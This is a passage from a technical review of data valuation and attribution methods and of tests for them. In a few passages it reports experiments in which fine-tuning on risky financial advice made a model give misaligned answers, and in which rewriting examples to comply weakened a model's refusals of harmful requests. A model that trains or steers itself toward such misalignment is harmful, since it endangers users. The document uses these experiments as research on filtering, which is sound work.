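A high score can mean either that an example is unusual and important or that its label is wrong. On clean data, removing the highest-scoring examples made accuracy fall fastest. Someone with a noisy dataset therefore has to check the highest-scoring examples by hand before deciding which to keep.

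DAVINZ, a related method published by Wu and colleagues in 2022, values data at initialisation, before the network is trained. It uses a bound on the network's error to estimate how a change in the training data would change test performance. Unlike the complexity-gap score, it uses the network that the buyer plans to train. Ki and colleagues note that DAVINZ can compare subsets of the data but has no efficient way to value single examples.

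### Training a model without removing anything

Some methods train models but do not estimate the effect of removing an example. Data-OOB (Kwon and Zou, 2023) trains many models, each on a bootstrap sample of $n$ examples drawn at random from the $n$ available, with repeats allowed. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the data. An example's value is the share of the models trained without it that predict its recorded label. With 1,000 models, about 370 are trained without a given example. If 300 of those predict its label, its value is about 0.81.

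Data-OOB needs no validation set because it tests each training example against the rest, but it relies on most labels being right. A rare but correct example can get a low value. A mislabelled example can get a high one if the dataset includes copies of it, since models that weren't trained on one copy may have been trained on another. In tests on all of CIFAR-10, Kessler and colleagues found that Data-OOB detected wrong labels well but did poorly on images that an attacker had altered.

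LossVal, from Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues (2024), in *LossVal*, learns the values during a single training run. Each training example has a weight $w_i$, which starts at 1, and training adjusts the weights and the model together to minimise

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i\Big)\times\text{OT}_w^2.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$, and $\text{OT}_w$ is the transport distance from the weighted training inputs to the validation inputs. The first factor lowers the weights of examples that the model fits badly, and the second lowers the weights of examples that look unlike the validation data. Each example's weight at the end of training is its value.

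Wibiral and colleagues corrupted 5% to 20% of the examples in six classification datasets and tested how well different methods found the corrupted ones. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LossVal | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Data-OOB | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Data Shapley | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
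| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| LAVA | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

LossVal trained for 30 epochs here, while the retraining methods trained each model for only five. With five epochs, LossVal scored 0.45 for finding wrong labels, still the highest. At 30 epochs, removing the transport distance left its score for wrong labels unchanged but lowered its score for noisy features from 0.20 to 0.15. LossVal therefore finds wrong labels almost entirely through the weighted loss.

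LAVA did much worse on wrong labels here than in the experiments by Just and Kang, where it beat every other method tested. This may be because they first trained a network on 10,000 clean validation images and measured distances between its internal features, which would have separated the classes well.

Finding bad data is easier than choosing new data. Wibiral and colleagues also used each method to decide which car crash tests to add to a training set. The model's squared error was 0.234 before any tests were added, 0.244 after adding tests chosen with LossVal, and 0.237 after adding random tests. They describe LossVal as the best method for this task, but their figures contradict that. The standard errors were about 0.01, so no method was clearly better than random selection.

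Neural dynamic data valuation also uses a single run. It gives each example a state $X_i$, a list of numbers that changes at every step. One force pulls the state towards the average of all the states, another is learned, and there is some random noise. At the end, the method computes

$$U_i=-X_i\cdot Y_i,\qquad \phi_i=U_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}U_j,$$

where $Y_i$ is proportional to minus the gradient of the example's weighted final cost. To first order, $U_i$ is proportional to how much that cost would fall if the example's state moved to zero. This is different from the effect of training without the example.

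In *Error Estimate and Convergence Analysis for Data Valuation*, Liang, Gao and Zhang (2025) aim to prove that the training process converges if its functions are smooth. On three datasets of text, images and electricity records, the losses fell as predicted. But the process can converge on useless values, and the paper's only evidence about the quality of the values comes from Half Moons, a small artificial dataset.

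### What the scores still depend on

Distance-based values usually depend on a model in practice, although researchers often describe them as independent of any model. Just and Kang measured distances in the feature space of a network they had trained on the validation set, and Kessler and colleagues used a pretrained network. KAIROS trains a classifier to check labels. If a network does not separate two kinds of example, the distance measured between them will also be small.

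Choosing a kernel can amount to choosing a model. With the kernel $k(x,x')=xx'$, the squared MMD is the squared gap between the means of the two datasets. In the running example, this equals the validation loss of the model that predicts the mean. Deleting a single point therefore changes the squared MMD by that point's leave-one-out value.

These methods don't depend on details of training such as the random seed, the learning rate and the number of steps, but they still need clean validation data. A buyer without any can use volume or Data-OOB, but volume ignores labels, and Data-OOB requires someone to choose the models for its ensemble. Wibiral and colleagues found that Data-OOB worked better with logistic regression than with a neural network.

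Scores that don't measure loss changes are also harder to interpret. Wibiral and colleagues concede that LossVal's weights can't be used to tell whether, or by how much, removing an example would change performance. They add that most applications don't need this information, which is reasonable for cleaning data but not for pricing it.

### Value that depends on what is already chosen

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) shows how badly a fixed list of values can work for choosing a small training set.

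Their basic model has $r$ equally large groups of interchangeable examples. One example from a group is enough to learn it, and each group with no chosen example adds $\rho$ to the error. Once someone has chosen an example from a group, the others have no value.

With two or more examples per group, every leave-one-out value is zero, as it is for duplicated examples. Every Shapley value is $\rho$ divided by the size of the group, so these are all equal too. Taking the $k$ highest-valued examples is then the same as choosing at random. In a large dataset, this covers on average

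$$r\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1r\big)^k\Big)$$

groups. With ten groups and ten choices, that is about 6.5. Someone who recalculates the values after each choice covers all ten.

This gap matters most when there are about as many choices as groups, and it disappears when there are many more choices than groups. If the groups differ in size, a fixed ranking that favours small groups can do better than random selection.

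Bai and Zhi then tested real images, using features from a pretrained network. They chose ten CIFAR-10 images to train a simple classifier.

| How the ten images were chosen | Classes covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest nearest-neighbour Shapley values | 5.3 | 43% |
| At random | 6.3 | 54% |
| Highest value within each class | 10 | 68% |
| Greedy coverage | 9.0 | 78% |

Greedy coverage adds one image at a time, without using labels, choosing the image that most improves how well the selection represents the whole dataset. When labels were available, choosing the most typical image in each class did better still on three of four datasets, by 8 to 17 percentage points, and tied on the fourth.

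Labels help less if they are too broad. Bai and Zhi picked 100 images from CIFAR-100 using only its 20 broad categories, then tested the resulting classifier on all 100 classes. Choosing the most typical images in each category gave 24% accuracy, while greedy coverage within each category gave 42%.

To choose between balancing the labels and using coverage, the paper sorts the features into as many clusters as there are labels and scores how well the clusters match the labels, from 0 to 1. It balances the labels if the score is above 0.45 and uses coverage otherwise. This rule worked for the five datasets with detailed labels but failed for the broad categories, which scored 0.466. The paper recommends trying both approaches when the score is close to the threshold.

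Choosing data for coverage fails when the features do not reflect the groups that matter. In Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds, most birds appear against their usual background. The hard cases are the birds that don't. The pretrained network grouped the pictures mainly by background. With 20 pictures chosen for coverage, accuracy on the worst group was 21% to 23%, compared with 36% for random choice and 43% for balancing the two labels. Balancing the four true groups gave 67%, but this requires knowing the groups.

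Coverage also fails on corrupted data, because outliers look like new groups. When Bai and Zhi corrupted 30% of CIFAR-100, at least 97% of the images that coverage selected were corrupted, and accuracy fell to 1%, no better than guessing. Removing the less typical half of the data before applying coverage raised accuracy to 39%. A single score per example can therefore be a useful filter, even if it is a poor guide to which examples to combine.

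### Matching the method to the purpose

A counterfactual is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, such as training without an example. People can clean data without one, because they can check a suspicious label or image directly. Buyers can also rank datasets before a purchase without a counterfactual, but setting a price based on how much the datasets would improve a model requires one.

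Selecting a subset requires a different counterfactual, which is how much each candidate would add to the examples already chosen. Coverage measures estimate this from the examples' features, but only training can confirm the estimate.

Explaining what caused a single output requires a counterfactual. Applying LAVA to a single validation example would only rank the training examples by their distance from it, and a similar example may have had no effect on the model. Influence functions (including the Bayesian version) and unrolling are better suited to finding causes, within the limits already described.

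| Purpose | Methods to try | What they require | Counterfactual needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong labels | LossVal, Data-OOB, nearest-neighbour Shapley | Clean validation data, except for Data-OOB | No, if someone checks the labels |
| Finding corrupted inputs | KAIROS, LAVA, or SAVA for large datasets | Clean validation data and good features | No, if someone checks the inputs |
| Ranking datasets before training | KAIROS or LAVA, or robust volume without validation data | A sample of the buyer's data, except for volume | No |
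| Setting a price by improvement in a model | Retraining with and without each dataset | An agreed model and utility | Yes |
| Selecting a small training set | A quality filter, then class balancing or coverage | Features or labels that reflect the groups that matter | Yes, for adding each example to those already chosen |
| Dividing credit for one training run | In-Run Data Shapley | Access to the run and validation data | Only for single training steps |
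| Explaining one output | Influence functions or unrolling | The trained model or a record of its training | Yes |

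## Testing the scores before acting on them

Scores can be good enough for one use and useless for another, so the test should copy what the user plans to do with them.

| Planned use | Test | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how a change in the data changes the model | Retrain on random subsets and compute the LDS | The scores and the retrained models rank the subsets in nearly the same order |
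| Choosing examples to remove or add | Remove or add the top-scored examples and retrain | The model changes more than it does for a random choice of the same size |
| Cleaning | Plant wrong labels | The planted errors come near the bottom of the ranking |
| Explaining an output | Plant facts or properties in the training data | The examples that taught them come near the top |

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang and colleagues caution that tests built around one application, such as finding label errors, measure only part of a method's quality. The LDS also measures only part of it.

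### An LDS from four subsets

If a fourth training point, 5, is added to the points 2, 4 and 9, the model still predicts the mean, 5, and the validation target is still 4. Each point now has a quarter of the weight, so the influence estimates are 1.5 for the 2, 0.5 for the 4, 0 for the 5 and −2 for the 9. The table covers four of the six possible pairs and uses the negative validation loss as the output.

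| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 2 and 9 | −0.5 | 3 | −2.25 | 3 |
| 4 and 9 | −1.5 | 4 | −6.25 | 4 |

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation for $m$ subsets is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Two of the differences are 1 and two are 0, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

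A random ordering of four subsets scores 0.8 or more one time in six, so that result is weaker evidence than it looks. Retraining a neural network would also be noisy. If an unlucky run had raised the loss for the 2 and 4 from 1 to 2.5, that pair would have dropped to third place and the LDS would have fallen to 0.4, even though the scores were the same.

Vary and colleagues calculated how much this noise lowers an LDS. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. With $R$ runs per subset, noise divides the correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. They derive this for the Pearson correlation and then convert to Spearman. The typical $\lambda$ was 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI. With five runs per subset, perfect scores would have an LDS of about 0.77 on CIFAR-10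 and 0.98 on QNLI, so two methods with the same LDS on different datasets may not be equally accurate.

Two training runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and remove its effect. In experiments, this reproduced the usual five-run LDS with half to a fifth as many retrainings.

Using few subsets also biases the Spearman correlation. The correction uses the Kendall correlation $\tau$ between the same two rankings:

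$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(m+1)\rho-3\tau}{m-2}.$$

In the four-subset example, $\tau$ is 0.67 and the corrected LDS is 1, but the LDS over all six pairs is 0.81. The correction removes the average error, but any single estimate can still be wrong, so it is most useful when the LDS averages over many test examples. On CIFAR-10, the corrected LDS from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected LDS from 96. Vary and colleagues have also released the outputs of their retrained models, including 12,000 for CIFAR-10, so anyone can test a new method on those tasks without retraining models.

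### What a high LDS leaves out

As noted earlier, the LDS does not account for the size of the predicted changes, and it tests only sums of individual scores. In the four-point example, the summed scores imply that removing both the 2 and the 4 will raise the loss by 2, but the loss rises by 8, from 1 to 9.

Testing on random subsets is also a weak check of the highest scores. If 50,000 training examples have normally distributed scores, the total score of a random 1% typically varies by about 22 times the standard deviation of a single score. The total for the highest-scoring 1% is about 1,330 standard deviations above that of an average 1%, or 60 times as much. An LDS on random 1% removals therefore tests the scores only for changes far smaller than the one expected from deleting the top 1%. The highest scores are also more likely than others to be overestimates, and top-scored examples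 often resemble each other, in which case their combined effect may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose ten training examples account for almost all of one prediction, and a method finds those ten but orders the rest at random. A random 1% removal misses all ten about 90% of the time, so the LDS mostly compares noise with noise. Removing those ten examples would show that the method had found the influential ones.

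Rubinstein and Hopkins covered more of the range by removing random sets, clusters of similar examples, and sets of $k$ examples drawn at random from the $2k$ with the highest scores. Drawing from this larger pool gives many test sets near the top of the ranking instead of one.

Common attributes cause a further problem. In *Concept-TRAK*, Park and colleagues point out that many attributes appear in more than half of the portraits in a standard dataset. Plenty of examples remain even after half the data is removed, and the model may keep generating the attribute until much more is removed, then change sharply. They prefer to check directly whether the top-scored images contain the attribute.

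The LDS still has some value. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces an influence method for large models, checked the LDS results against leave-one-out retraining. It chose 50 random training examples before computing any scores, removed them one at a time and averaged over training seeds. This ranked the methods in the same order as the LDS. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out tests as noisy rather than broken.

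### Removing the top-scored examples

The basic selection test removes the top-scored examples, retrains, and compares the result with removing equally many at random. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes a stricter version that also removes the bottom-scored examples and those with scores closest to zero. If the signs of the scores are meaningful, removing the top-scored and bottom-scored examples should push the prediction in opposite directions. Another version counts how many top-scored examples must be removed before the prediction flips.

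Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran the basic test on the language model OLMo 3 7B, which they fine-tuned on about 25,000 examples. They chose seven habits the model showed after fine-tuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each habit, they scored the training data in several ways and removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%. This clearly beat random removal only for refusal. Fewer than 0.2% of examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less.

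The ranking may have failed the test for reasons other than bad scores. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out most of the same habits, so Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them and that almost any assistant-style data would bring them out. If they are right, no ranking could have passed the test.

They also tried a case where they knew which examples caused the behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the risky advice makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

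| How the examples were chosen | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in the model's activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe, a small classifier on the activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0% |

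EK-FAC found more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but removing the examples it chose helped much less than removing those the activation method chose. Counting how many planted examples a method finds is therefore a poor substitute for retraining. Asking a language model to read the data, the most obvious method, worked best.

Whole documents are sometimes too large a unit to act on. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all the documents cut it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers instead corrected the scores for common words and isolated outliers, then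 penalised about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

Even exact values can fail a selection test, as Bai and Zhi's groups of interchangeable examples showed. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026) proves that the failure can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose there are eleven topics with ten duplicate examples each, and covering the first topic is worth 1 while covering any other is worth 0.99. The ten examples with the highest Shapley values then all belong to the first topic. Choosing them gives a utility of 1, while choosing one example from each of the ten best topics gives 9.91. The paper recommends removing duplicates, making sure the data cover the relevant cases, and only then selecting by score.

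### Reweighting or rewriting the same examples

When removal does no better than chance, the method may have picked the wrong examples, or removal may have been the wrong change to make. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to separate these explanations. They fine-tuned four open-weight models and ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and either deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the responses while keeping the instructions. They applied the same changes to random examples and kept the order of the data fixed.

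Deleting or upweighting the selected examples had weak, unstable effects, often no better than doing the same to random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses in the selected examples worked much better. Abstention rose when the new responses declined to answer and fell when they answered, and both effects were larger than when random examples were rewritten.

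They repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, this time with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a test of such refusals, where higher means safer. The model trained on the unmodified data scored 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Top-scored | Bottom-scored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Responses rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
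| Responses rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

According to the influence scores, doubling the weight of the top-scored examples should have made the model safer, and doubling the weight of the bottom-scored ones less safe. The opposite happened, though the differences were small. Rewriting had its largest effect on the top-scored examples, but the advantage over rewriting random examples varied. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting the top-scored examples to comply lowered the model's score from 0.792 to 0.334, compared with 0.346 for random ones. Rewriting the top-scored examples to refuse also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

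These results support using influence scores to find examples whose content is relevant to a behaviour. They are evidence against treating the scores as data values, because an influence function predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, and that prediction failed. Luo and colleagues say that rewriting does not test that prediction.

### Planted label errors

A cleaning test checks only whether bad examples rank below good ones. Suppose the 9 is a planted error among the original three points. Leave-one-out, influence, Shapley and LAVA all give it the lowest value, so all four get a perfect score. But their values for it are 0, −2.67, −3.75 and −4, and their values for the 2 range from 0.5 to 9.375. Someone using these values to pay contributors would pay different amounts depending on the method, even though all four did equally well on the test.

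The planted errors should also resemble the real ones. Random label flips are convenient, but they are usually easier to find than confusions between similar classes, as LAVA's results with cats among dogs suggest.

### Planted facts and properties

To test an explanation, the researcher has to know which examples taught the model something. Sindlinger and colleagues determined this by retraining models without the relevant sentences. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and kept only the test items that the model trained on all the data got right and the retrained model got wrong.

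Next they scored a sample of about five million training sentences. For grammar, they compared each sentence's influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", with its influence on the same sentence ending in "herself". They then counted how many of the ten sentences with the largest difference contained the pattern.

With the largest model and the best influence method, the share was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", up to 51% for questions with "which" and for words such as "anymore", and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". It was at most 35% for facts. The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 found reflexives 100% of the time, matched the best influence method on questions, and did worse on the rest.

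Many of the misses were related to the test item. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn how "himself" works. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, while 19% mentioned both. These misses may be real influences, but a reader looking for the source of a fact would not find it in them.

The comparison needs an incorrect version of each test sentence, which a user explaining an ordinary output rarely has. Without one, the rankings for reflexives and for words like "anymore" were much less reliable. Each model also came from a single training seed, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

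In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model, on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. For a fact that appeared in $N$ documents, they measured the share of those documents that ranked in the top $N$.

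TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The researchers then added distractors, which were documents phrased like the test question but about an unrelated function. These reduced TRAK's share to almost zero however many documents stated the fact. BM25 did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name.

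Part of the fall with repetition may not be an error, since the leave-one-out value of a repeated fact is close to zero. The test measures whether a method finds supporting documents, so a perfect estimate of leave-one-out effects could still do badly on it.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging over whole documents, in which only a few tokens carry the fact. They tried using gradients of the log-odds instead of the loss, and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with distractors, plain gradient products found 1% of the right documents. Either change alone raised this to 30–35%, and both together raised it to 100%.

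They then ran a removal test on an existing benchmark of real facts, averaging over eight retraining seeds. At the largest removal, switching to log-odds raised the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Switching to log-odds and keeping only the top tokens raised it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for gradient products. Keeping only the top tokens had mattered enormously for finding planted facts, but once the methods used log-odds, it changed the drop in this test by at most six points either way.

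### Agreement between methods

Checking one method against another is appealing because retraining takes so much computation. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 language models, fine-tuned from seven base models on five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words.

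For each test example, the researchers took pairs of training documents and used the difference between one method's scores for the two documents to predict which one another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it passed 65% only when one used shared words and the other used embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a user who wants a quick method to narrow down the candidates for a slower one should pick two of the same kind.

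Gradient products and their Hessian-adjusted version each predicted well how the other ordered pairs of training examples, although their full rankings had almost no correlation on average. The prediction comes from a regression with one input, fitted separately for each test example. The regression can learn to reverse the order, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two methods rank the data similarly for some test examples and in roughly opposite orders for others. Someone who used one method in place of the other could therefore remove training examples from the wrong end of the ranking.

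The study did not compare any scores with the results of retraining, so it cannot show which method is right. Two methods can also agree because they share a mistake.

### When a contributor wants a higher score

All the tests so far assume that nobody has designed the data to pass them. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* examines distributed training, in which several participants train a shared model while keeping their data private. A single participant could substantially raise its own measured value by adding small amounts of synthetic data, with almost no change in the model's accuracy. The added data also changed the other participants' values relative to each other. The manipulation worked across several datasets, models and valuation methods, and defences that look for unusual updates did not catch it.

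The person computing the values can bias them by choosing a favourable utility, but a dishonest participant can also raise their own value even when that person chooses the utility and calculates the values honestly. Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal this, so a payment scheme needs a separate test in which someone acts as a dishonest participant and tries to raise their value without improving the model.

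### A short protocol

1. **Fix the plan first.** Write down the use, the output function and the number of examples to act on before computing any scores. Keep one set of test examples for tuning and another for the final result.
2. **Choose the baselines.** Always include several random choices of the same size. For text, add BM25 and, if affordable, a language model that reads the examples. Matlin and colleagues recommend giving every baseline the same total compute, including what the attribution itself used.
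3. **Run the LDS if the use depends on prediction.** With both corrections, 32 subsets and two seeds per subset are a reasonable start, for 64 trainings. Without them, about 100 subsets and five seeds take 500. Remove the same share of data as the real decision would, and add some sets from near the top of the ranking.
4. **Carry out the planned action on a small scale.** Retrain after acting on the top-scored, bottom-scored and random examples, with the same seeds for each. Eight seeds are a sensible minimum, but a small effect may need far more, according to the $8s^2/d^2$ rule.
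5. **Make planted tests difficult.** Include duplicates, look-alike texts and errors of the kind that the real data probably contain.

A report of the test should give the subset size, the number of subsets and seeds, the noise between runs, the result for every baseline, and the predicted changes beside the actual ones. Uncertainty intervals for the linear datamodeling score (LDS) should come from resampling the subsets. Resampling only the test examples makes the intervals too narrow, because all the test examples are evaluated on the same retrained models.

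Some results should stop a particular use:

- If acting on the top-scored examples does no better than acting on random ones, the scores should not decide what to delete or buy.
- If text matching does as well, there is no reason to compute influence scores for that task.
- If upweighting and deletion move the model in the wrong direction, nobody should call the examples helpful or harmful.
- If the order changes from seed to seed, claims about single examples have to go, though claims about groups may survive a test of their own.
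- If the predicted changes have the right order but the wrong size, the scores can still rank data but cannot set payments.
- If a participant can raise their own value without improving the model, payments should not follow the scores automatically, however well they did on the other tests.
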